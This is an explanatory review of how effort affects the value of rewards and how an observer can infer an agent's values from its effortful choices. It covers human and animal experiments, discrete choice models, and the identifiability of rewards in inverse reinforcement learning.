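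The younger adults valued $2 for the 4-back the same as $0.98 for the 1-back, and the older adults valued it the same as only $0.40 for the 1-back. The harder levels remained less attractive after the researchers accounted for participants' speed and accuracy. Participants were paid for keeping up their effort, not for their score, so they weren't avoiding the harder levels just because mistakes would lose them money.

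The difference between age groups may not hold for effort in general. *Aging and Economic Preferences* (2023), a meta-analysis, found no significant overall effect of age on effort preferences. It found some evidence of an effect for mental effort, but from few studies.

Within each age group, some people nearly always chose the 1-back and others always chose the harder level. The task can't measure how strongly the second group preferred the harder level. Someone who enjoys a hard puzzle might pay to play the 4-back, but the highest value the task can record for the $2 offer is $2.

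*Worth the 'EEfRT'?* (Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues, 2009) introduced the Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task, which clinical researchers now use widely. On each trial, the player chooses between an easy job and a hard one. The easy job is 30 button presses in 7 seconds with the index finger of the preferred hand, for $1. The hard job is 100 presses in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand, for between $1.24 and $4.30. Finishing the job wins the money with a probability of 12%, 50% or 88%, which the player sees before choosing.

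Treadway and colleagues gave the task to 61 people to study *anhedonia*, a loss of interest or pleasure that is common in depression. The odds of choosing the hard job were about 16% lower for each increase of one standard deviation in anhedonia score, which is a small effect. *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation in people* (2023) used a different kind of test and found no difference in how hard people with high and low anhedonia squeezed for rewards. Neither study recruited patients with depression.

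Choosing between a hard and an easy trial involves time as well as effort. A hard trial took about 30 seconds and an easy one about 15, and players had only 20 minutes in total, so choosing hard trials meant fewer chances to win. Someone who refuses a hard trial may dislike the work, care little about the money, or be saving time for better offers.

### Dopamine and willingness to work

In experiments by the neuroscientist John Salamone and others, a hungry rat can press a lever several times for tasty pellets or eat ordinary chow in the cage. In another version, it can climb a barrier in one arm of a maze to reach a large portion of food, or walk down the other arm to a small one. Healthy rats often press the lever or climb the barrier. Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, review what happens when researchers block the chemical messenger dopamine,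 or deplete it in a brain region called the nucleus accumbens. The rats switch to the chow or the small portion, though they still eat and can still tell the better food from the worse.

The free-food tests give less support than they seem to for many researchers' conclusion that dopamine helps animals work for a reward without affecting how much they enjoy it. When both foods are equally easy to get, a rat's choice shows only which one it prefers. If a rat used to value the pellets far above the chow and now values them only slightly more, it would still take the pellets when they were free but would stop pressing the lever for them.

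Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine-producing cells. Patients take drugs that partly make up for the loss, so researchers can test the same person with and without medication. In *Dopamine enhances willingness to exert effort for reward in Parkinson's disease*, Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2015) showed 26 patients cartoon trees with 1 to 15 apples. To collect the apples, a patient had to squeeze a grip at between 60% and 110% of their maximum force. On average, patients were as likely to accept a squeeze as to decline it at about 93% of maximum force when on medication and 89% when off it. Their maximum force hardly changed (360 newtons on medication and 354 off it), so greater strength doesn't explain why they accepted harder squeezes on medication.

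In *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease*, Le Heron, Plant and colleagues (2018) tested 39 patients, about half of whom had clinical apathy. Medication mainly made patients accept more offers that combined high effort with high reward. Apathy mainly made them reject offers with low rewards, whether or not they were on medication. Two patients can therefore turn down the same number of offers for different reasons.

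The anterior cingulate cortex also seems important. It lies near the midline at the front of the brain and connects strongly to areas that control movement. Klein-Flügge and colleagues cite work in which damage to this region disrupted choices about effort but not choices about delay. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which processes rewards and lacks those connections, disrupted choices about delay but not effort. This fits the behavioral evidence that people treat effort and delay differently.

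### More pull from the reward, or less cost?

Researchers disagree about whether dopamine makes agents work harder by making the reward more attractive or by making the effort less unpleasant. The difference matters to an observer trying to infer how much an agent values the reward. If a patient on dopamine medication squeezes harder to earn apples, he may want the apples more, or he may want them as much as before but find the squeezing less unpleasant.

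Costello and colleagues tried to separate the two in 62 patients with Parkinson's disease, half of whom also had depression. Their model of each patient's choices was:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + rR + eE)))

Here r is the patient's sensitivity to reward, e is their sensitivity to effort (normally negative), and b is their general readiness to accept offers. Medication raised sensitivity to reward in patients without depression but had no clear effect on it in patients with depression. Medication also had no clear effect on sensitivity to effort in either group, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect.

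This result favors the first explanation, but choices alone can't confirm it, because doubling an agent's consistency β has the same effect on its choices as doubling every reward and cost. If medication halved a patient's costs and doubled his consistency, the two changes would cancel for the costs and leave only the rewards doubled. Leaving aside the general readiness b, he would look in this model like a patient who had become more sensitive to reward. That would take two changes of just the right size, so the simpler explanation is reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about consistency that nobody checked separately.

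Periche-Tomas and colleagues describe a study that recorded brain activity in rhesus monkeys. Dopamine neurons responded to the size of the expected reward and much less to the upcoming effort. Neurons that release noradrenaline, another chemical messenger, became more active as the monkeys exerted more effort.

Some studies of mental effort suggest the opposite. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (Periche-Tomas et al., 2025), participants learned how to respond to various images and then took a surprise test of which images had earned them more reward. People tend to value rewards less when they had to think hard to get them. Methylphenidate, a drug that raises dopamine levels, reduced this tendency, which suggests that effort counted less against the rewards. But the paper also cites work in which the drug made people more willing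 to do demanding mental tasks by increasing the weight they gave to the benefits. Methylphenidate also raises noradrenaline, so neither result can be attributed to dopamine alone.

Findings on drugs that block dopamine are also mixed. *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning* (2026) cites evidence that blocking D2 dopamine receptors can make effort more unpleasant. But in research that Periche-Tomas and colleagues review, sulpiride, a D2 blocker, made people more willing to exert mental effort. They suggest that the drug mostly blocked the receptors that normally limit dopamine release, and so increased dopamine overall.

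In the grip tasks, dopamine probably affects the pull of rewards more than the cost of effort, but it may well affect both, and differently for physical and mental work. Other chemicals can also change the cost of effort. In a study of 58 healthy volunteers, those who took escitalopram, an antidepressant that acts mainly on serotonin, for eight weeks were more willing to squeeze a grip for money than those who took a placebo. Using a model, the researchers attributed this to a lower cost of effort and found no change in how much people valued the money.

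### What the curve does to an observer's estimate

Suppose an observer knows that a reward is worth 2 to an agent, and sees that the agent will accept an effort of at most 0.4 to get it. The agent will accept an effort of at most 0.8 for a second goal. How much is the second goal worth to the agent?

On the linear curve, the first choice gives 2 = 0.4k, so k is 5 and the second goal is worth 5 × 0.8 = 4. On the parabolic curve, it gives 2 = 0.16k, so k is 12.5 and the second goal is worth 12.5 × 0.64 = 8. The parabolic estimate is twice the linear one, even though the observer has seen the same two choices and measured both efforts perfectly. The second goal is worth more than the first on both curves, so switching between them changes the size of the gap but not the order of the goals.

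The estimate also depends on what the agent could have had instead. Suppose that in both cases it could have taken something worth 1 for no effort. The linear and hyperbolic curves now both value the second goal at 3, and the parabolic curve values it at 5. If the effortless alternative to the second goal was worth 2, the linear estimate rises to 4 but the hyperbolic one rises to 6, because a given effort reduces the reward by a fixed proportion on the hyperbolic curve and by a fixed amount on the linear one.

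The observer can find out which curve applies by testing the agent with more rewards of known value, such as sums of money. In the original example, she could offer a reward worth 6 at an effort of 0.8. An agent on the linear curve would accept, because that effort lowers the reward's value by only 4. On the parabolic curve, the same effort lowers it by 8, so the agent would refuse. Real agents don't always make the same choice, so she would need to repeat the offer several times.

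An observer should also test with stakes close to the ones she cares about. Klein-Flügge and colleagues found that effort reduced value less steeply when the effortless option was £2 than when it was 40 pence. Subtracting a fixed amount for effort would produce some of this difference in proportional terms, since 20 pence is half of 40 pence but a tenth of £2. However, they report the same pattern when they measured the loss in absolute terms. A curve fitted to choices about pennies may therefore overstate how much effort puts someone off when the stakes are high.

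### Fatigue, illness and fitness

Grip experiments scale the force to each person's maximum, but an observer outside the laboratory usually sees only the force. Suppose two people each squeeze a stiff handle with 200 newtons, and neither would have squeezed any harder for the reward they got. One has a maximum of 500 newtons and the other 250, so their efforts are 0.4 and 0.8. If both have the same curve as the agent in the last example, the reward is worth 2 to the stronger person. It is worth 4 to the weaker person if the curve is linear and 8 if it is parabolic, so overlooking a difference in strength causes a larger error with the parabolic curve.

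The curve relating effort to a reward's value can change, so measuring strength solves only part of the problem. Vitošević, Filipović and colleagues (2026), in *A Piece of the Neuroeconomic Puzzle*, reviewed 12 studies of how people weigh effort and how much they exercise. Mentally tired people were less inclined to choose exercise over sitting still. In one experiment, a single bout of exercise made people more willing to work for rewards than a session of sitting did. Elite endurance athletes were willing to exert more effort than non-athletes, and their willingness declined in a different pattern as the effort rose. Vitošević and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low because the studies were few, varied and mostly observational.

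A person's curve may shift during an experiment. In the button-pressing task, the odds of choosing the hard job fell by about a quarter over 50 trials, although participants completed nearly every job they started. Klein-Flügge and colleagues found no such decline, probably because participants had to squeeze on only a minority of trials. An observer who watches someone work all afternoon might mistake tiredness for a loss of interest.

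Illness can also make people less willing to work for rewards. People with depression are often less willing to work for larger rewards, and Periche-Tomas and colleagues describe research in which people with depression also rated effortful tasks as more demanding. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* (2021) cites several studies in which people with schizophrenia were less willing to work. The effects of short-term sickness are less clear. In two studies, researchers gave healthy volunteers a bacterial toxin that causes inflammation. The volunteers chose high effort less often in one study, but did better on trials with high effort and high reward in the other.

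The same problem arises when we judge how much people care about others. In *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease* (2025), patients could squeeze a grip to earn rewards for themselves or for an anonymous stranger, and medication increased their motivation to work for the stranger. Someone who saw a patient only on medication would probably think him more generous than someone who saw him only off it.

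The timing of the effort also matters. Johnson and Most (2022), in *Taking the path of least resistance now, but not later*, asked people how much a $20 reward would be worth to them if they had to do demanding mental work for it immediately, in a day or in a month. People valued the reward less when the work came sooner. A friend's promise today to help someone move house next month is therefore weaker evidence of how much he cares than his turning up and carrying the boxes.

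## When effort adds value

Some people climb mountains because the climb is hard, and people will pay more for a box they assembled themselves than for the same box ready-made. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviewed many such findings and concluded that effort is costly but can also add value. The discounting curves in the previous section leave out this added value. They all slope downward, so in them a reward is always worth less to an agent who has to work harder for it.

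An agent may benefit from the effort itself, even if it fails, or the effort may make its product worth more. Inzlicht and colleagues found more evidence that people value the products of effort than that they value effort itself. An observer who ignores these possibilities can badly misjudge how much an agent values a goal.

### Effort as its own reward

Let J be whatever the agent gets from the activity itself, such as enjoyment, pride or relief from boredom. Then:

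U = R + J − C

If the agent acts, the observer can conclude only that the goal's value, R, is greater than the effort, C, minus the enjoyment of that effort, J. Suppose the man who climbs the hill to the café spends 3 units of effort and gets 2 units of enjoyment from the climb. The café must be worth more than 1 to him, but it needn't be worth more than 3. If he gets 4 units of enjoyment, he would climb even if the café were worth nothing to him.

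Animals of many species will work for food even when identical food is freely available, a behavior known as *contrafreeloading*. They must be getting something from the work besides the food, so an observer can't count every lever press as effort made for the food.

Some people behave similarly. In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of participants kept choosing to sort numbers even when it earned them no extra money. Their reasons included finding the task interesting, not wanting to sit and wait, and wanting to stay in practice. Some may also have wanted to impress the experimenter.

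But someone who chooses a harder task may just find it easier than other people do. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants strongly preferred an easy task overall, though some occasionally chose a difficult one, especially when it might bring a larger reward. How much the difficult task slowed them down helped predict these choices. So some people who seem to seek effort may be like the fit man on the hill, who climbs because he finds it easy.

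### Does mental effort feel bad?

*The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies, covering 4,670 participants and 358 tasks, from computer tests to flight simulators. All the studies used the same questionnaire, which asks people how much effort a task took and how frustrated they felt. For each additional point of effort, negative feelings rose by 0.85 points on average. The link was weaker in Asia than in Europe or North America, but it was present in all three, and in both varied and repetitive tasks.

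David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant. They suggest that people play chess despite the effort, because winning and feeling competent more than make up for it.

In *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) consider this conclusion premature. They argue that the questionnaire's effort item measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely people think. They also doubt that the studies covered thinking people choose to do for themselves. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* supports this second objection. People in that study tended to feel bad about effort a task required and good about effort they chose to put in. However, people may choose to put more effort into tasks they already like.

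David and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the meta-analysis. Only 11 of the tasks paid people according to how well they did, so those who worked harder usually got nothing extra. They may have resented being underpaid rather than disliked the effort.

An observer doesn't need to settle this dispute to estimate how much the agent values the goal. If a chess player dislikes concentrating but loves feeling competent, the feeling of competence counts toward J and the strain counts toward C. If she enjoys concentrating, J is larger or C is smaller. Either way, the observer needs the difference between J and C, and one who counts only the strain will overestimate how much she cares about winning the prize.

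In the Neuroscience News article *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*, Nathalie André describes a 2026 review that treats effort as a neutral cost, like money. She points out that people and animals prefer the easier route when the rewards are equal, but not when the harder route brings enough extra benefit. They would behave the same way if effort were unpleasant, so this pattern doesn't show that effort is neutral. But even if it is, an observer can still learn what an agent values from where it puts its effort. Spending money isn't painful in itself, yet what people buy reveals something about what they value, because they can't spend the same money twice.

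### Liking what one has suffered for

We might expect people who travel a long way to see a film to like it more than people who see it nearby. One reason is that only keen viewers would make the trip, and the usual inference from cost to value relies on this. But the trip itself may also make people like the film more.

Aronson and Mills, in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), separated these explanations by randomly assigning how hard it was to join a group. They recruited 63 college women for a discussion group on the psychology of sex. To get in, a third of the women had to read aloud 12 obscene words and two explicit passages from novels, and another third read five milder words, such as "virgin" and "petting". The rest joined without a test. All the women then heard the same recording of a supposed group meeting, which Aronson and Mills had made as dull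 as they could.

The women rated the discussion and its participants on 17 scales, each from 0 to 15. Their total ratings averaged 195.3 after the severe initiation, 171.1 after the mild one and 166.7 with no initiation. That is about 11.5 points per scale after the severe initiation and 10.1 after the mild one. Only one woman refused to take the test, so the difference can't be due to less interested women dropping out.

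Aronson and Mills explained the result using Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*. On this theory, people are uncomfortable believing both that they suffered to join a group and that the group is boring, so they persuade themselves that the group is better than it is. Psychologists call this *effort justification*. Self-perception theory instead holds that people infer their own tastes from what they do. If so, the women were applying something like the naive utility calculus to themselves, seeing how much they had endured to join and concluding that they must have wanted to.

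In *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do?*, Kamau repeated the experiment with 70 people and paid about half of them for completing the initiation. The effect of a severe initiation depended on whether they were paid. Both theories are consistent with this, since someone who was paid has another explanation for enduring the initiation.

In a later, large test of dissonance theory, 39 laboratories asked 4,898 people to write essays against their own opinions (Sleegers et al., 2024). The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their opinions more than people who don't, but the researchers found no significant difference. This weakens the case for Aronson and Mills's explanation, but it isn't a failed replication of their result, because writing an essay is very different from going through an initiation.

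People also value things more if they made them. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA effect*, named this tendency after the furniture company whose customers assemble what they buy. In one study with 52 people, those who had assembled a storage box were willing to pay 63% more for it than people who received one ready-made. In another, people bid about 23 cents for origami they had folded, while others bid about 5 cents for the same pieces. The effect disappeared when people failed to finish or took their work apart, so enjoying the work can't be the whole explanation. But the origami result might reflect people's attachment to their own creations as much as the effort of making them.

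Inzlicht and colleagues cite studies in which locusts, starlings and rats valued food more if it had followed harder work or a worse state. Locusts seem unable to justify past effort, so a simpler explanation is contrast, in which food seems better to an animal that is tired and hungry. The effort doesn't have to be for the reward. In *Cognitive effort increases the intensity of rewards* (2024), rats took more cocaine if they had just done a mentally demanding task.

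The evidence from pigeons is weaker. In 2000, Clement and colleagues reported that pigeons preferred signals they had worked harder to see. A later paper, whose abstract is on the Behaviorist Book Club website, reports six failed attempts to replicate this. The pigeons had to peck once for one signal and 20 or 40 times for another, and on average they mostly showed no preference.

### Asking before or after

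If effort raises the value of its product, the answer to "how much does he want it?" depends on when the observer asks. Inzlicht and colleagues suggest a formula in which the value of an outcome grows in proportion to the effort E:

V = R × (1 + wE)

Here w is the strength of the effect. Suppose a free coffee is worth 4 to the man at the bottom of the hill, each unit of effort costs him 1, and w is 0.1. After a climb of 3 units, the coffee is worth 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 to him. If an observer asks him what the coffee is worth, his honest answer will be lower before the climb than after it.

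Whether effort raises a reward's value may depend on who gets the reward. In *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, past effort raised the value of rewards people earned for themselves, but effort lowered the value of rewards for others before, during and after the work. So a helper who seems unenthusiastic afterward may have cared more at the start than he now appears to.

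The added value changes the man's choices only if he foresees it. If he doesn't, he will refuse any climb that costs more than 4, and an observer can infer from his choices what a free coffee is worth to him. If he does, he will accept any climb for which 4 × (1 + 0.1C) is greater than C, or any cost up to about 6.7. An observer who simply subtracts costs from rewards would then conclude that the coffee is worth about 6.7 to him, although a free one is worth only 4.

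People sometimes seem to value effort before they make it. In studies that Inzlicht and colleagues review, people donated more to charity when the fundraiser was a five-mile run than when it was a picnic. They also gave more to a shared pool of money when giving meant holding their hands in ice water. The reviewers call this the *martyrdom effect* and describe the evidence as preliminary.

Asking people how much effort a goal took may not help much. According to *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions*, judgments of value and effort influence each other, while most models of choice treat them as independent. Someone may say a climb was hard partly because he cared about what was at the top.

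### Costs already sunk

A *sunk cost* is something the agent has already spent and can't get back. Suppose the whole climb to the café takes 7 units of effort. After 5 units, the man learns that his favorite cake has sold out, so the visit is now worth only 3 to him. He should keep going, because he has only 2 units of climbing left, but he wouldn't have set out for a visit worth 3. If the observer counts the whole climb, she will conclude that the visit is still worth more than 7 to him, but his decision to continue shows only that it is worth more than 2.

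Now suppose that without the cake the visit is worth only 1. He should turn back, but he may keep going because he doesn't want to have climbed for nothing. Inzlicht and colleagues list this as the *sunk cost effect*, in which people who have put more effort into something are more likely to keep pursuing it. If he does keep going, even a lower bound of 2 on the visit's value would be wrong.

To test for a sunk cost effect, an observer could compare people who climbed to that point with people who got a ride there. Both groups have the same distance left to the same café. She should choose at random who gets the ride, since people who volunteer to climb may want the coffee more. If the climbers are more likely to continue, their past effort is keeping them going. Tiredness would tend to make them less likely to continue, so the test could miss a weak effect but is unlikely to show one that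 doesn't exist.

### Effort that used to pay

The psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed that effort becomes attractive, or at least less unpleasant, when it has often led to rewards. He called this *learned industriousness*. David and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which Eisenberger's team rewarded five rats for running back and forth in an alley five times, and another five for doing so once. The rats that had to run more for their rewards also worked harder at a new task, pressing a lever. The sample was tiny, but Eisenberger's 1992 review covered about 100 studies.

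In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022), Clay, Mlynski and colleagues tested the idea in people. For about 15 minutes, 121 participants did the *N*-back memory task while sensors recorded how forcefully their hearts contracted, a sign of effort. One group earned more money for exerting more effort, and the other received random amounts. Both groups then chose how hard to make a set of arithmetic problems, on a scale from 1 to 5, knowing they would get no more money and no feedback.

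The group that had been paid for effort chose an average difficulty of 3.10, compared with 2.87 for the other group (p = 0.029). Without an adjustment for how good participants thought they were at math, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.055). Clay and colleagues then ran five online experiments with 1,457 people in total, paying one group more for harder tasks. Only two of the experiments found a significant difference, but the combined difference across all five was 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.33).

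The effect therefore seems real but small, at least after such short training. However, Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025), in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"*, describe the evidence in a similar study as mixed on whether people later chose harder work in an unrelated, unpaid task. They reran the study's analysis and confirmed its main results but collected no new data.

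Clay and colleagues note that their participants may have come to want harder tasks without coming to enjoy them more. An observer would make the same mistake either way, because people would still be choosing hard work partly for reasons unrelated to the goal. The observer can look for learned industriousness by watching the agent do other things. Someone who just loves climbing will seek out hills, while someone who has learned to value effort should also choose harder puzzles.

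Learning can also have the opposite effect. Clay and colleagues suggest that people rewarded only for success may come to associate hard tasks with failure and avoid them. An observer who saw such a person turn down a difficult job might wrongly conclude that he cared little about the pay.

### Finding out what the effort was for

An observer who suspects that the man isn't climbing just for the coffee can change his options. She can have coffee brought to his door, tell him the café is closed, or offer him a free cable car ride to the top. The table shows what he should do in each case if he makes no mistakes.

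| Why he climbs | Free coffee at home | Café closed | Free cable car |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants the coffee and dislikes climbing | Stays home | Stays home | Rides |
| He loves climbing and doesn't care about coffee | Climbs | Climbs | Climbs |
| Coffee he has climbed for is worth so much more to him that it outweighs the effort | Climbs | Stays home | Climbs |
| He wants the coffee and enjoys the climb a little, but not enough to outweigh the effort | Stays home | Stays home | Rides |

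We can distinguish a man who loves climbing from one who loves coffee he has earned if the café is closed. The climb still has value for the first man, but effort adds value for the second only when he gets the coffee.

Offering an easier route can change the motive that the observer is trying to measure. People give more to charity when fundraising is hard, but Inzlicht and colleagues report that they are less likely to take part in a hard fundraiser when they can see an easy one for the same cause. Effort that felt meaningful can seem pointless next to an obvious shortcut. So if the man takes the cable car, he may still have valued the effort on days when there was no cable car.

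The tests also can't distinguish the first man in the table from the last. If the climb takes 3 units of effort and the last man gets 2 units of enjoyment from it, he behaves exactly like someone who hates climbing, but an observer who counts the full 3 units will overestimate how much he wants the coffee.

She can measure his enjoyment by charging for the cable car. If money and effort are measured in the same units, a man who gets nothing from climbing will pay up to 3 to avoid it, while one who gets 2 units of enjoyment will pay only up to 1. To find out what the coffee itself is worth to him, she can close both the path and the cable car and see how much he will pay to have it delivered.

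## How costs in known units fix the scale of value

Charging for the cable car helps the observer because the fare is in dollars. Earlier examples measured climbs and coffees in "units", but a real observer can't read such numbers off an agent's behavior. She can find out how many dollars or minutes the agent will spend, or how many meters it will travel, to get a reward, and express the reward in those terms.

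### Why choices alone have no unit

An agent's choices stay the same if all its rewards and costs double and its consistency β halves, because β(R − C) doesn't change. An agent with a reward of 4, a cost of 3 and a β of 1 therefore makes the same choices as one with a reward of 8, a cost of 6 and a β of 0.5.

Economists usually set the scale of utility by convention. Utility has no units, so a researcher can rescale it until the random part of people's choices has a standard size (Hess and Train, 2017, *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*). The estimated coefficients, which measure how much each feature of an option counts, then also reflect how consistently the agent chooses. A large coefficient may mean that the agent cares a lot about the feature or that it chooses very consistently. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, fixes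 the scale at 1, with the note that a scale that is "not identifiable" still exists.

### Putting a price on 20 minutes

Suppose a toll road saves commuters 20 minutes compared with the free road. When the toll is $2, 73% of them take it, and when the toll is $6, 27% do. Let R be the utility of the time saved, m the utility of a dollar and p the toll in dollars. Then:

P(toll road) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R − mp)))

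This rule gives 73% when β(R − mp) is 1 and 27% when it is −1, so the two tolls give two equations:

βR − 2βm = 1

βR − 6βm = −1

Subtracting one from the other gives 4βm = 2, so βm, the money coefficient, is 0.5 per dollar. Putting that back into either equation gives βR = 2. The observer still doesn't know β, R or m separately, but β cancels when she divides:

R/m = βR / βm = 2 / 0.5 = 4

The commuters value the 20 minutes at $4, or $12 an hour. Dividing βR by the 20 minutes gives a time coefficient of 0.1 per minute. Slides from the Choice Modelling Academy (2025) define the value of time as the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient, which here is 0.1 / 0.5, or $0.20 a minute, again giving $12 an hour.

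The slides also show how to write the model in money from the start. For the toll road, this form is:

P(toll road) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5(4 − p)))

With the reward in dollars, the model makes the same predictions as before, such as 50% of commuters paying a $4 toll and 12% paying an $8 toll, and 0.5 is the consistency β per dollar. In a city where 95% of commuters paid a $2 toll and 5% paid a $6 toll, the money coefficient would be about 1.5, but the time saved would still be worth $4. So a cost in a known unit lets the observer separate how much people want something from how consistently they choose it.

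The observer could use a unit other than dollars. For these commuters, a dollar is worth 5 minutes, so the observer could measure value in minutes. With an animal, the observer might use meters walked.

### When the calculation goes wrong

The observer needs to see at least two different tolls. If the toll had always been $2, she would know only that β(R − 2m) is 1. Any value of the time above $2 would fit, such as $3 with a money coefficient of 1, or $6 with a coefficient of 0.25.

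The estimate also depends on drivers noticing what they pay. Suppose they pay automatically and register only half of each toll, so that $4 feels like $2. If they are evenly split at a toll of $4, the 20 minutes are worth $2 to them, but an observer who uses the posted tolls will infer $4. Drivers can also misjudge the benefit. If they register the full $4 but think the road saves 40 minutes, they value their time at $6 an hour instead of $12.

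A toll that rises and falls with the reward causes a different problem. Suppose the road costs $2 at quiet times, when it saves 20 minutes, and $6 at rush hour, when it saves 40. At $12 an hour, the time is worth $4 and then $8. Each is $2 more than the toll, so 73% of drivers take the road at either time. An observer who overlooks the extra minutes will conclude that drivers don't care about the toll. Her money coefficient will be zero, so she can't divide by it. She can recover the right answer if she records the minutes saved, as long as nothing else about the road changes between quiet times and rush hour.

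Often something else does change, or the road has another attraction. Small and Verhoef (2007), in *The Economics of Urban Transportation*, treat travelers' willingness to pay for saving time and for more reliable journeys as separate quantities. If the toll road is also more reliable, part of the $4 pays for that. Setting the tolls at random would stop them from being correlated with the time saved, but it wouldn't show how much of the $4 is for reliability unless reliability also varied separately from the time saved.

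### Comparing one person with another

The 73% and 27% could describe one commuter over many mornings or many commuters on two mornings. In the second case, each commuter might be perfectly consistent, with 27% valuing the time at more than $6, 46% at between $2 and $6, and 27% at less than $2. The low money coefficient would then reflect differences between commuters. To tell which is true, the observer would have to watch the same commuters face different tolls repeatedly.

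Even then, she can't fully explain how the drivers differ. Suppose one driver has a time coefficient of 0.1 per minute and a money coefficient of 0.5 per dollar, and another has coefficients of 0.2 and 1.0. Both value their time at $12 an hour. The second driver may choose more consistently, or may care twice as much about both time and money. Hess and Train note that many published papers claim to separate differences in consistency from differences in taste, but argue that no available model can. Anything that makes people's coefficients rise and fall together, such as some shoppers liking both rebates and cheap loans, looks the same as a difference in consistency.

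A researcher who lets tastes vary across people must also assume a distribution for them. She can specify it for the coefficients or directly for willingness to pay. *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to Pay Space* explains that the two approaches are equivalent in principle, but that the convenient distributions researchers normally use have different implications in each. For example, if βR is 2 for everyone, a driver with a money coefficient of 0.5 would pay $4, and one with 0.05 would pay $40. A harmless-looking spread of coefficients can therefore imply that a few people would pay very large sums.

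A common unit doesn't make different people's values comparable. Suppose a student values her time at $12 an hour and an executive values his at $60. The student would give up at most $20 or 100 minutes for a concert ticket, and the executive at most $60 or 60 minutes. The executive therefore values the ticket three times as much as the student does in dollars, but less than she does in minutes.

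Both measurements are correct, but they don't establish who wants the ticket more. The observer has found R/m for each person, and m, the utility of a dollar, may be much higher for the student. Measuring in minutes has the same problem, because the utility of a minute may also differ between them. To compare their desires, she would have to assume that some cost matters equally to both, and she can't tell from their choices which one does.

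### Recovering a whole reward function

The toll road involves one decision and one reward. AI researchers study a more general problem called *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an agent moves through a series of situations, or *states*, and an observer tries to infer the reward it gets in each. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate this problem to economists' work on revealed preference. As before, many reward functions can fit the same behavior, and no simple model of how rewards lead to behavior is entirely right.

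Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an observer who can put a perfectly rational agent in different environments. The agent's behavior in one environment may fit several reward functions, but they proved that an observer who can design the environments freely needs only a small number of them to choose between these functions. She still can't tell a reward function R from αR + c, for any positive number α and any constant c. For example, an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or cents.

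A known cost or payment fixes α. If the only difference between the first and second states is that the agent receives $5 in the second, then a gap of 1/3 is worth $5, and the best state is worth $15 more than the worst. The constant c stays unknown, but it doesn't affect the gaps.

When agents make mistakes, the observer also has to know how noisy their choices are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents whose noise level is λ, which plays the role of 1/β. They showed that every reward function that fits an agent's behavior has the form:

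R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and v(s) is the total value it expects from state s onward. E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state, and γ, the discount factor, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. The observer knows π from watching the agent, but she can choose any function v and still find a reward function that fits. The agent may move to a state because it likes that state or because the state leads to a better one. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 30 unknown rewards but only 20 independent observed probabilities, which leaves 10 numbers free.

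Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can determine the rewards, apart from a constant, by seeing behavior under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a test for whether two environments are different enough. They also showed that no number of agents or environments is enough if the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, including what the agent does. For instance, if nothing a person does affects how much sun she gets, her choices can't show how much she loves sunny days. The observer can infer more if she can assume that the reward depends only on a few known features.

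Both papers treat λ as known. If it isn't, the scale problem returns, because doubling both λ and v doubles every reward without changing the behavior. A known cost can solve this problem. Suppose two actions have the same consequences, except that one costs a dollar more, and the agent takes the cheaper one 73% of the time. The log of the odds is 1, so λ is $1. This sets the unit but doesn't determine v, so an observer who has seen only one environment still can't tell which states the agent likes for their own sake.

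These results also require the agents to have the same reward function. Combining the behavior of a patient person and an impatient one works only if both want the same things to the same degree, and people's choices can't justify that comparison between them.

### Costs now and rewards later

Drivers pay the toll and save the time on the same morning. When the reward comes later, the observer also has to know how much the agent discounts the future. Suppose someone will pay at most $90 today for a concert a year from now. If a year's delay cuts a reward's value to her by 10%, the concert will be worth $100 to her when it happens. If the delay cuts it by 40%, the concert will be worth $150.

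In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who uses the logistic rule with the wrong β can still rank every possible course of action correctly. The ranking is not guaranteed to be correct under any other mistake about how the agent chooses. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that even a tiny error about discounting can leave the observer with a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. In 2022 they had expected a small error of this kind to do little harm, but had not analyzed it.

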